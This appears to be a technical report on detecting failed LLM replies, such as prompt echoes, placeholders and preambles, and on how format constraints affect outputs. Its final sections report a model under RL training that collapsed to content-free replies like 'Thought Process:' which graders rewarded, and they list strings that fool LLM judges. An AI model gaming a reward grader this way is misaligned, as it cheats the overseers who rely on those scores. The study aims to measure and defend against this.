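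JSON mostly made the models' common answers even more common. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories. The models that had given the most unusual answers changed most, especially DeepSeek V3.2, which fell from 2.63 to 1.32 bits. Only six models individually changed by a statistically significant amount, all of them toward the common answers. But the format could also change which answer a model gave most often. Claude Fable 5 named cerulean as a colour in all 20 JSON attempts and in none of the 20 chat attempts.

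Enforcing the JSON schema made little difference beyond asking for JSON in the prompt. On the 36 models that supported enforcement, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.53 with enforcement.

None of this matters when a field has one correct value, such as the kettle's capacity. It may matter for ten thousand product descriptions that shouldn't all sound alike, but a study of single words can't show how much.

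The templates also caused some replies to return the name of the slot instead of filling it, such as "[city]" for a city, or just "answer" or "word". These replies are both placeholders and prompt echoes, because the model copied the placeholder from the prompt. Most came from the CSV and brackets formats. Parikh counted them as failed replies, under a rule added to the cleaning rules that the study shares with the census. The shop would risk the same failure if it wrote `{"description": "<your description>"}` in its prompt. A filled-in example is probably safer, because it has no empty slot to copy.

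Granite, an IBM model, looked unusually original when asked for CSV because it got the format right only about 1% of the time. When the analysis program found no valid CSV, it took the last word of the reply as the answer. These words rarely matched other models' answers, so Granite's surprisal appeared to rise by 1.49 bits, as if its answers had become nearly three times as rare. To avoid counting format failures as creativity, Parikh left models out of the comparison for any format they could not reliably produce.

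### The dispute over accuracy

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether requiring a format also makes answers less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with requested formats and with JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. On reasoning tasks, such as school maths problems or joining the last letters of several names, accuracy generally fell as the format became stricter. On classification tasks it often did not fall, and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose medical diagnoses much more accurately in JSON mode.

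Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. Putting the reasoning field first in the schema fixes this.

Other losses seem to come from failures to parse the replies. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on the maths problems when the prompt only asked for JSON and 23.4% when it also specified the fields. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main reason for the gaps they found. But they also report that parsing failed on 60% of this model's JSON replies to those problems, which would explain nearly all of this drop.

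In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blamed the prompts and the parsing. He works for .txt, a company that builds schema-enforcement software, so he had a commercial interest in the answer, but some of his objections are easy to check. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, describe any fields or mention JSON. The researchers also used a second language model to extract the answers from free text. When Kurt scored one set of their recorded replies in three ways, he got 35% correct with a strict pattern-matching rule, 57% with the second model and 61% with a more flexible set of rules.

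Kurt then reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Accuracy was slightly higher with enforcement than without it each time, at 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The four-point gain came from a test of 150 questions, so it amounts to six answers and could easily be chance. He concluded that structure improves performance, but his figures are better evidence that the large losses on this model came from the set-up.

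Lee and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They scored maths answers with one fixed grader for every format, after finding that their rule-based scoring missed correct answers inside markup. This cut the average measured loss on those problems from 10.1 to 6.6 percentage points, which supports Kurt's complaint about parsing but still leaves a real loss. They also ran the same prompts with and without enforcement to separate its effect from that of the request. Across six open models, requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Parikh found the same pattern for variety, where the request caused nearly all the loss.

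A likely reason is that the request changes how much reasoning the model writes down. Of about 110,000 formatted replies, 71% were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question. Correct answers became wrong most often when the reply's length changed most, whether it got shorter or longer.

In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt merely asked for a format. The paper also cites a causal analysis that found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a recent commercial model will lose much accuracy when asked for a format.

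The shop should pay more attention to the writing test. Lee and colleagues asked five models for texts in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and a grader rated them 4.8 to 15.7 points lower than plain texts on a 100-point scale. Removing the markup before grading made little difference, so the prose itself was worse. They did not test prose inside a JSON field, where the markup is much lighter.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested much smaller models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. On the main set of reasoning tasks, enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but cut accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The enforced schema had room only for the answer, so the models could not work anything out first. The practical loss was smaller, because many of the correct answers without enforcement were in broken JSON that a program could not have used. The share of replies that were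 both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. But valid replies with wrong answers, which raise no error, rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

In a second test, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every reply was valid in both conditions, but 91.5% of entries were correct when the prompt asked for JSON and only 48.0% with enforcement. All 104 wrong entries with enforcement had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, and 102 of them had no other error. Such a narrow fault looks more like a quirk of one model with one schema than a general loss of ability. Another small model, SmolLM2, became more accurate with enforcement.

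Both studies found that models do better when they solve the task before formatting the answer. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second request. This raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a version that uses fewer tokens, in which the model reasons freely within a single reply and format enforcement begins only when it produces a trigger token.

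### When a plain instruction shortens the reply

Even an instruction about wording can make a reply less thorough. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (April 2026), Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues asked models 40 open questions, such as how vaccines work, with and without a small restriction. Some restrictions banned a punctuation mark, such as the comma, and others banned a common word, such as "the". A grader compared the restricted and unrestricted replies side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. Across seven models, the restrictions lowered the average rating by 14 to 48%. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which reply was which, found similar drops in the three models they judged.

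The restrictions made replies less informative as well as shorter. Without commas, Llama 3.1 8B's average reply shrank from 685 tokens to 297. In a smaller sample across three models and all the restrictions, replies kept only about half of the factual claims. The models could write fuller answers within the rules if they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer. Rewriting without commas or without "the" kept 59 to 96% of the original length, depending on the model.

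Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested an instruction very close to the one Anthropic recommends. It banned openers such as "Certainly!" and added "Start directly with the first substantive sentence of your answer." Llama 3.1 8B's rating fell by 17.6% and Qwen 2.5 7B's by 40.4%, and Qwen's replies shrank from 448 words to 113. The researchers believe the friendly opening leads these models into a learned pattern for long, detailed answers. The models may also have learned that people who want no pleasantries tend to want short answers, which would produce the same result.

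They tried this instruction only on those two small models from 2024, so the size of the loss may differ in current models. The questions also set no length, while the kettle prompt asks for 100 words, which should make the model less likely to cut the description short.

A developer can test for the effect by generating a few dozen replies with and without the instruction and comparing them in pairs. Rating each reply separately is much less sensitive. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same grader measured an average loss of 3.5% across the word and punctuation bans when rating replies one at a time, and 23.4% when comparing them in pairs.

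## Detecting the failures with rules

A rule here is a short program that looks for a fixed pattern in a reply or compares a count with a limit. It takes almost no compute, and anyone can see why it flagged a reply. Simple rules can detect all four failures in the kettle example, but they also flag some good replies. When failures are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the correct detections.

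The order of the checks matters. The program should first save the raw reply, then set aside provider errors and cut-off replies, which the serving software reports. It can then look for repeated instructions and placeholders in the raw reply, search the beginning and end for remarks to the user, and finally remove headings and count the remaining words.

### Repeated prompts

A simple measure of prompt echo is the share of the prompt's longer lines that reappear word for word in the reply:

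$$\text{echo share} = \frac{\text{prompt lines over 12 characters found verbatim in the reply}}{\text{all prompt lines over 12 characters}}$$

In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) recorded this share for models that write code, after trimming the spaces around each line. Ignoring short lines avoids matches on fragments that any reply might contain.

The kettle prompt is a single line, so its echo share can only be 0 or 1, and an echo that dropped the last word would score 0. Splitting the prompt at semicolons and at the ends of sentences works better. This gives ten pieces, all longer than 12 characters except "3,000 watts", which has 11. The echo contains all nine of the longer pieces, while the good description contains none, though it comes close with "brushed-steel", which the prompt writes without a hyphen.

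A low score doesn't rule out an echo. A reply that repeated only the two instructions would contain two of the nine pieces, while a good description could copy several facts word for word. The shop should count the instructions separately from the facts, because a description may well include "two-year guarantee", but there is no reason for it to include "Return only the description".

Comparing runs of five consecutive words also catches echoes that change the line breaks or leave out a few words. If $P$ is the set of five-word runs in the prompt and $R$ is the set in the reply, two shares are useful:

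$$\text{copied share of the reply} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad \text{repeated share of the prompt} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|P|}$$

The kettle prompt has 43 words, which gives 39 runs. A full echo scores 100% on both measures. If the model repeated the prompt and then wrote the 83-word description, the copied share of the reply would fall to 32%, but the repeated share of the prompt would stay at 100%. If it repeated only the two instructions, the copied share would be 100% and the repeated share 28%. A program that used only one measure could miss one of these two echoes.

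A run of five words is a reasonable length to check for with this prompt. The longest run the good description shares with the prompt is "behind the spout". Checking for runs of four words would flag the preamble "Here is a 100-word description of your kettle" as copying, because the prompt contains "a 100-word description of".

Some tasks require copying. A proofread text should be almost identical to the original, and a summary may need to quote its source. For such tasks, the program should compare the reply only with the instructions, not with the supplied text. Neither measure detects a reply that paraphrases the prompt, such as "You would like a short text about a kettle".

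### Bare headings

The program detects a label-only output by removing headings and labels and counting the remaining words. It can delete lines that start with `#`, lines entirely in bold, and any short phrase that starts a line and ends in a colon. In the kettle heading, this removes "Product Description:" and leaves three words. The good description has 83, so a minimum of 50 words would separate the two.

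A minimum-length check can let a bare heading through if it runs before the label is removed. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) used a language model to rewrite web text for training other models. Its cleaning program stripped labels such as "Toddler-friendly paraphrase:" and then kept passages of 50 to 5,000 characters. The kettle heading would pass that minimum with its label, at 51 characters, but fail without it, at 30.

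The program also discarded passages that ended in a letter, on the assumption that a finished text ends in punctuation. That rule would catch the kettle heading, but it would also reject a good headline or a list without full stops. With a later set of prompts, the researchers instead extracted the text between a pair of tags, which they found much simpler than using the label patterns.

The minimum length is best chosen before looking at the results, because a limit chosen afterwards can exclude inconvenient replies. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had models continue English and Czech texts. They removed preambles and refusals, then excluded any text shorter than a minimum they had set in advance for each language. They kept the excluded texts in a raw archive, since a preamble that spoils a study of vocabulary may be what another researcher wants to study.

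### Placeholders and the exceptions they need

Most placeholders are words in square brackets. A regular expression, which is a formal pattern for searching text, can find them:

`\[\D[^\]\n]{1,40}\](?!\()`

This pattern matches an opening square bracket, a character that is not a digit, up to 40 more characters on the same line and a closing square bracket, unless a round bracket follows. It finds "[Brand Name]" and "[wattage]" in the kettle reply but skips numbered citations such as [1] and Markdown links. A second pattern should match template variables such as `{{brand}}`, and a third should match replies that contain only the slot's own name, such as "description" or "your description".

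The exceptions depend on the material. *UltraX* (2026), which cleans web text for training, removes "[Image]" where there is no image but keeps necessary citation markers. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) also exempts citations when it uses a language model to find stray brackets. An editor's "[sic]" is legitimate too, though the pattern above would flag it.

Brackets in computer code cause more trouble, because `prices[item]` looks just like a placeholder. One solution is to remove the code before applying the rules. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) deletes blocks of code from chat replies and replaces each piece of code within a sentence with a single stand-in word. It does this to count sentences and phrases correctly, but the same step would prevent these false alarms. However, the rules would also miss a real placeholder inside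 the code, such as "[your password]".

A placeholder may also come from the source text. The student essays in that study contained masked names such as "Generic_Name" to protect the writers' identities. A model that translates or corrects such an essay should keep the mask. The program can therefore ignore any placeholder that was already in the supplied text, as long as it still flags slots copied from the instructions.

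### Remarks at the beginning and end

Instructions alone don't always prevent preambles. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used a small open model to write conversations and forum posts. The model tended to begin with remarks such as "Certainly! Here's a Reddit-style post..." even though they had told it not to. They used pattern matching to remove such remarks from the beginning and end of each text.

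For the shop, the opening patterns could include "Sure", "Certainly", "Of course" and "Here is", and the closing patterns could include "Let me know", "Would you like" and "Hope this helps". The program should check only the first and last sentences, because a letter or story may legitimately contain "Let me know" in the middle. In the kettle reply, "Sure!" matches an opening pattern and "Let me know if you'd like a shorter or more playful version!" matches a closing one.

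If the program removes only the first sentence, it can delete "Sure!" and leave "Here is a 100-word description of your kettle:" at the top. After each match, it should therefore test the new first sentence, until one doesn't match.

A good description can also begin with "Here is", as in "Here is a kettle for people who drink a lot of tea." A preamble usually has another sign, such as a colon or a blank line before the content. The rule in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) checks only the first sentence. If the part before a colon or blank line contains a phrase such as "Here's a paraphrase", the rule cuts that part. If suspicious words remain and can't be cut cleanly, it discards the whole text. Discarding is sensible for training data, where losing one text hardly matters, but the shop needs a description for every product.

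Rules based on layout can help detect failures even when the wording is unfamiliar. In essays by language models, *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* removes a heading at the top, which it treats as the title, and any text that a horizontal line separates from the essay, such as a note to the reader. The second rule could delete part of an essay if the model used a line as a section break.

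To find phrases nobody has thought of, the shop can count how many replies contain each five-word run. Banerjee and colleagues discarded every text containing a run that occurred in more than 5% of all texts, because their model kept reusing a few stock templates. They also discarded texts that repeated any five-word run more than twice, a sign of a repetition loop. The shop shouldn't discard descriptions so freely, because a run like "The guarantee lasts two years" may be common and correct. Instead, a person can read the most common runs in a few minutes and pick out the remarks to the user.

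The table gives the results for the five kettle replies, with the prompt split into pieces and a minimum of 50 words.

| Reply | Prompt pieces repeated | Copied share of the reply | Words left | Placeholders | Remark at the beginning or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good description | 0 of 9 | 0% | 83 | 0 | None |
| Prompt echo | 9 of 9 | 100% | 43 | 0 | None |
| Bare heading | 0 of 9 | 0% | 3 | 0 | None |
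| Placeholder text | 0 of 9 | 0% | Over 50 | 2 | None |
| Preamble and closing offer | 0 of 9 | 0% | Over 50 | 0 | Both |

The echo also falls below the minimum length, but only because this prompt is short. A longer prompt would pass that check.

### Other languages

A list of English phrases will miss "Claro! Aqui está a descrição", a Portuguese equivalent of "Sure! Here is the description". Rules based on position avoid this problem. *CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, uses the loose scoring that Zhou and colleagues introduced for English. This scoring checks each reply with its first or last line removed, whatever words that line contains.

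The shop would still need phrase lists for every language its models might use. These may include English even when the shop asks for another language, since several of the models in Milička and colleagues' study sometimes wrote English or a mixture of languages when asked for Czech. Length limits need adjusting too, because a program that finds words by looking for spaces can't count them in Chinese or Japanese. It should count characters instead.

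Counting common word sequences works in any language with spaces. In Milička and colleagues' Czech texts, models wrote "jaký je váš názor" ("what is your opinion") 994 times, and the phrase was not among the ten most common four-word sequences in the human texts. Someone who knows Czech would have to read some examples to find out whether it was a closing question to the user or an ordinary question within an article.

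### The one-word census as a worked example

For the one-word census, Parikh cleaned replies from 105 models with a short list of rules. The program first puts a reply into lower case and removes punctuation and emoji. Each later rule prevents one kind of error but could introduce another, shown in the last column. These possible errors are inferred from the rules, and Parikh did not report how often they occurred. The final rule comes from the companion study of JSON and other formats.

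| Rule | Error it prevents | Error it could introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last alphabetic word | Losing "blue" from "A common color is blue." | "Blue is a common color" becomes "color", and "New York" becomes "york" |
| Reject debris from the chat template | Counting a stray marker as an answer | Losing a good answer with a marker beside it |
| Reject replies of more than 15 words | Counting the last word of a cut-off chain of reasoning | Losing a long sentence that ends in a good answer |
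| Reject bare acknowledgements such as "Okay." | Counting a polite noise as an answer | Losing "okay" as an answer to "Pick a word" |
| Reject single letters | Counting a stray letter as an answer | Losing C, the programming language, as an answer to "Name a language" |
| Reject the name of the category or slot | Counting "[city]" as a city | Losing "word" as an answer to "Pick a word" |

The program also merges plurals with singulars, and spelling variants such as "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus" according to a table that Parikh reviewed.

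As written, these rules would accept a short refusal. "Sorry, I can't help with that" has six words and contains no debris, so its last word, "that", would become the answer.

To check whether lenient cleaning had affected the census, Parikh rescored every model without the multi-word replies and the repeated category words. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.999, where 1 means an identical order. Phi-4, the model with the most unusual answers, lost only 0.14 bits from a score of 5.30. Anyone who publishes results from cleaned replies can run the same test with a strict and a lenient version of the rules to see whether their conclusion depends on the cleaning.

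The rule about slot names mattered more. When prompts asked for an answer in square brackets, average surprisal rose by 0.16 bits without the rule and by 0.13 bits with it. Almost a fifth of the apparent gain in originality therefore came from models returning the slot's name instead of filling it in.

### Filters learned from a model's mistakes

With hand-written rules, someone has to think of each pattern. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, had a language model write the rules instead. Their method, called PALLA, works as follows:

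1. Collect outputs from the model under study, between 50 and 500 depending on the task.
2. Use an automatic checker, such as a compiler, to separate valid outputs from invalid ones, and group the invalid ones by error.
3. Show both kinds to a second model, GPT-5.4 mini, and ask for short Python functions that recognise the invalid ones.
4. Test each function on the collected outputs. Keep it if it catches errors and rejects almost nothing valid. Otherwise send it back with the reason, up to a fixed number of times.

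Each function is a *prefix filter*. It checks the beginning of an output while the model is still writing, so the software can abandon a bad attempt and start again.

A filter only has to suit one model and one kind of task. If $o$ is an output that the model produces on that task, the requirement is

$$\Pr(\text{the filter rejects } o \text{ and } o \text{ is valid}) < \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. This allows rules that would be wrong in general. One filter for Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, rejects any program in the language TypeScript that begins with a space or a blank line. Nothing in TypeScript forbids this, but when this model began that way, it almost always went on to leave the function empty. Gemma 3 12B often puts a line break before a perfectly good solution, so the same filter would reject most of its work.

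Kim and colleagues tried the method on five open models and four tasks: two kinds of programming, designing molecules, and summarising conversations without revealing private data. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the filters caught 44.9% to 99.3% of the invalid outputs that the models produced without filtering. A few filters often accounted for most of the outputs caught. For Qwen2.5 7B on one programming task, all 20 filters together caught 74.2% of the invalid outputs, and the three most active caught 51.7%.

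The exception was Gemma 3 12B on TypeScript, where the filters caught only 4.0%. Its programs compiled 95% of the time, which left just 25 bad examples to learn from. The shop would have the same problem, because if 1% of its descriptions fail, 500 replies will contain about five failures, probably of different kinds. A compiler also can't check product descriptions, so a person would have to label the examples first.

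The shop also can't assume that one model's filters will work on another. On the summaries, a model's own filters caught an average of 83.4% of its errors and 68.1% of other models' errors, because all the models tended to leak names in similar ways. On programs in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, the averages were 69.4% and 24.4%.

Removing one error can expose another. Of 500 TypeScript programs written by Qwen2.5 1.5B, 260 failed with the same syntax error. After the first round of filters, only 7 had that error, but a different error rose from 23 cases to 51. Kim and colleagues therefore ran three rounds of learning.

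Prefix filters work poorly on closing remarks. Llama 3.1 8B often added an explanation after its TypeScript code, and the software could reject the output only after the model had written the whole solution. With filters, the model used about five times as many tokens per program. For a stored reply, a rule that checks the last sentence takes much less computation.

PALLA's test on valid outputs is the part most worth copying. Before using a hand-written rule, the shop can run it on a few hundred descriptions that someone has read and approved. Every description the rule flags is a false alarm, and reading the flagged descriptions will often show how to narrow the pattern. The shop should repeat the test when it changes its model or prompt.

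### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the shop has 10,000 replies, of which 1% are failures. Its rule flags 95% of the failures (its *sensitivity*) and passes 98% of the good replies (its *specificity*).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good replies | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags are right, or 32%. The rule makes mistakes on just 2% of the good replies, but there are 99 times as many good replies as failures. With failure rate $p$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share of flags that are right is

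$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of flags that are right to only 34%. Raising the specificity to 99.8% would increase it to 83%, because false alarms would fall from 198 to about 20. It is therefore worth requiring a colon or a blank line after "Here is", even if the rule then misses an occasional preamble.

The problem is worse for rarer failures. Verma found prose before the JSON in 0.2% of attempts. At that rate, about 9% of the replies flagged by the same rule would be real failures. Running several detectors also adds false alarms. If four detectors each flag a different 2% of the good replies, together they flag 8%, or 792 descriptions.

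The number of flags is also a bad estimate of the failure rate. Here the rule flags 2.93% of replies, almost three times the true rate. If the shop knows the rule's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the flagged share $q$:

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.0293 + 0.98 - 1}{0.95 + 0.98 - 1} = 0.01$$

When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the shop assumed 97% instead of 98%, the formula would give a failure rate slightly below zero, so reading the flagged replies is safer.

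### Checking a sample by hand

Before anyone reads the replies, the shop should define each failure in writing, with an example and a borderline case. Readers should see the prompt and the raw reply but not the rule's result, which could influence them. For each reply, they record which of the four failures it has, if any, and whether it still contains the full description. Refusals, cut-off replies and factual errors need their own labels. It helps if two people label the same 50 or so replies separately and compare their answers, because disagreements usually reveal a gap in the definitions.

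In this example, the shop can read all 293 flagged replies to find out how many flags are correct. It must also read a random sample of the 9,707 replies that passed, because any failures the rule missed are among them. If the shop uses several models or prompts, the sample should include replies from each, because failures often cluster in one of them.

Suppose the readers check 300 of the 9,707 replies that passed and find no failures. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the shop can be fairly confident that the failure rate among all the replies that passed is below about 1%. But 1% would be about 97 replies, so the rule could still have missed as many failures as it caught. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or about ten missed failures, the readers would have to check 3,000 replies and find no failures.

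## Using a language model as detector or grader

Rules fail when a reply talks about the requested content instead of supplying it. Suppose a model answers the kettle prompt like this:

> The text opens with the brushed-steel finish, then covers everyday use, including a short passage on cleaning. It mentions how quickly the water boils and why the base suits left-handed customers. The tone is friendly throughout, and the last sentence reassures buyers by mentioning the length of the shop's guarantee.

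This reply has 55 words, no placeholder, no remark to the user and no five consecutive words from the prompt. It passes every rule in the shop's program, but it doesn't describe a kettle. Recognising that requires some understanding of meaning, which a second language model can provide.

*AutoVerifier* (2026), a system for checking short answers, uses a rule to reject replies that describe how to look up a person's name when the question asks for the name itself. If the decision depends on whether two names mean the same thing, the rule gives no verdict. The shop can likewise send a model only the replies that its rules can't settle.

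### One question for each failure

A model can work as a *detector*, which reports whether a failure is present, or as a grader, which judges how good or correct a reply is. The shop should ask the detector's questions first and in a separate request. If it only asks for a score from 1 to 10, a 3 could mean a dull description or no description at all. A prompt for the detector could read:

> Below are another model's instructions and its reply. Do not judge how well the reply is written. Answer each question with yes or no.
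>
> 1. Does the reply contain a product description that a shop could print?
> 2. Does the reply repeat or paraphrase the instructions?
> 3. Does the reply contain a gap that someone still has to fill?
> 4. Does the reply contain a remark to the shop, rather than to its customers?

The last question needs the words "rather than to its customers" because a good description may also say "you", as in "a limescale filter that you can lift out". Separate answers also help the shop decide what to do with a reply. If the answers to the first and last questions are both yes, the shop can trim the reply and keep it.

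*Variation in Verification* (2025) contains a prompt of this kind for maths. It instructs the model to check only whether a reply provides a final answer, and not to judge whether that answer is correct. A reply that sets up an expression but never evaluates it counts as having no final answer. The prompt treats a cut-off reply as an attempt at an answer, which is another reason to set those replies aside first.

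*SCI-Verifier* (2025) instead uses one request with three grades: correct, incorrect, and a third for incomplete, repetitive or refused replies. This saves a request and still separates failures from wrong answers, but the model may grade a failed reply as correct or incorrect.

### The artifact filter, a worked prompt

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* contains a longer detector prompt. Its researchers disabled parts of language models to see whether the output would resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They had to separate speech-like errors from mechanical breakdown, so they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a prompt that lists five kinds of artifact:

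- stray brackets, delimiters or emojis
- unnatural repetition of a word or punctuation mark, such as four or more full stops in a row
- loops of words or word fragments, such as "tion tion tion"
- stock assistant language, such as safety refusals, apologies and "As an AI..."
- repetition of a whole sentence

Any one of these artifacts is enough to flag a text. As a tie-breaker, the model should let a repetition pass if it could serve a human purpose, such as hesitation. One of the four worked examples that follow is a speaker who stammers "I I I", which the model should not flag. The model must reply with a JSON object containing its reasoning, a true-or-false verdict and the kinds of artifact found, in that order.

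The definitions, the tie-breaker and the positive and negative examples are worth copying. The list would not suit the shop, because it has no entry for a repeated prompt or a bare heading, and it puts refusals and chatty framing under one label. A detector that follows one of the examples may also miss preambles such as "Sure!", because the example's text begins "Sure, here are some examples" but the model answer flags only the stray brackets later on.

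The researchers adjusted the prompt to make the filter's labels match a set of human labels, but they don't report how often the two matched. A linguist and a clinician then reviewed the texts the filter had flagged. Their review would have revealed false alarms but not missed artifacts, so the filter's accuracy is unknown.

A second model in the same study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did badly at a similar task. The researchers gave it 181 answers from altered models and asked which of five options described each speaker. Four options were ordinary speech or types of aphasia, and the fifth was "Not human speech (garbled machine text)". At least one of two human experts considered 52 of the answers to be machine failures. DeepSeek chose the fifth option for only two of those 52 and labelled 47 of the others as Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia.

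The experts' labels were uncertain, since one marked 50 failures and the other 24. The lack of an option for machine failure made matters worse. In a second set, DeepSeek had to say only whether the speaker had aphasia, and it answered yes for 20 of 25 machine failures. Both questions presuppose a speaker. The artifact filter's prompt defines breakdown and includes a direct question about it, which is probably safer, although nobody ran the two prompts on the same texts.

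### How graders accept replies without content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often graders accept replies that contain nothing to grade. They found the problem by accident while training Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, compared each reply with a reference answer, and the smaller model earned a reward whenever the grader accepted its reply.

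The training collapsed, and the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, containing only openings such as "Solution" and no actual solution. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's replies were just "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader marked about 90% of these label-only outputs as correct.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such replies. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the equivalents of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Twelve graders, two of them trained by the researchers, judged each reply against every question in five benchmarks. None of the ten replies contains an answer, so a grader was wrong whenever it accepted one.

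The table shows the share of questions on which each grader accepted the reply. The mixed benchmark covers many school and university subjects, and MATH consists of secondary-school competition problems. The last two columns cover all ten replies and all five benchmarks.

| Grader | "Thought process:", mixed subjects | "Thought process:", MATH | Average | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
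| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 88.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.8% | 89.3% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67.0% | 87.8% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 54.1% | 38.6% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.7% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 23.8% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 17.3% | 55.2% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
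| Multi-sub RM | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B (the researchers' own) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B (the researchers' own) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Testing a grader on one benchmark is not enough. On the mixed subjects, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Thought process:" 0.5% of the time and never accepted a blank space, but on MATH it accepted the blank space 57.7% of the time.

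The general-purpose graders already had instructions to answer "NO" to any solution that was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, so the errors did not come from a missing instruction. They also don't show up in the usual check of a grader, its agreement with people on ordinary replies. On 500 such replies, Qwen2.5 72B reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.88 with human judges. Ordinary replies nearly always contain an answer, so a high kappa is weak evidence of how well a grader judges replies without one.

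Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of with the reply. The researchers occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B accepted the empty replies on 82% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, and a model of that size and age could not have solved most of them.

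### What reduced the errors

The best remedy was to add examples of bad replies to the grader's training data. Multi-sub RM is a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained to grade on an existing set of 160,000 graded replies. Zhao and colleagues sampled 20,000 questions from that set, had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which typically just states what the problem requires. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original set and trained Qwen2.5 7B on the combined data. None of the ten test replies was in the training data.

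The average acceptance rate was 12.6% for the untrained model, 1.1% after training on the original set and 0.1% with the added sentences, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a grader. The added sentences made more difference to the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%, and they barely reduced agreement with people (a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91).

Leaving the question out of the grader's prompt also helped, particularly in maths. When Qwen2.5 72B was given only the reply and the reference answer, its average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On open questions from many fields, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. In those fields a grader often needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent, so the researchers recommend the change only for maths.

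Asking the grader to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not reliably help. Qwen2.5 72B improved from 51.4% to 5.3% on the mixed subjects but got worse on school arithmetic, from 87.6% to 95.5%. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on the same problems. The researchers tested the two techniques only together, so it is unclear which one caused the changes.

A list of banned replies would not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the ones they had tried. On half of the school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted one of the phrases they found, "Let's do this step by step."

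### Graders released in 2026

The models in that study are now old, and retests on newer ones are scarce. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 content-free replies on 471 maths problems. The graders included two open models released in 2026, both run with reasoning mode off. Qwen3.8 27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other 12 replies. Qwen3.6 35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% but a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7%.

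The newer graders clearly handle the phrase that fooled the older ones better, but one of them still has a serious flaw that testing only "Thought process:" would miss. An opening brace is also a plausible failure in practice, since a JSON reply that stops after its first character would contain nothing else. There appears to be no published retest of this kind on the 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

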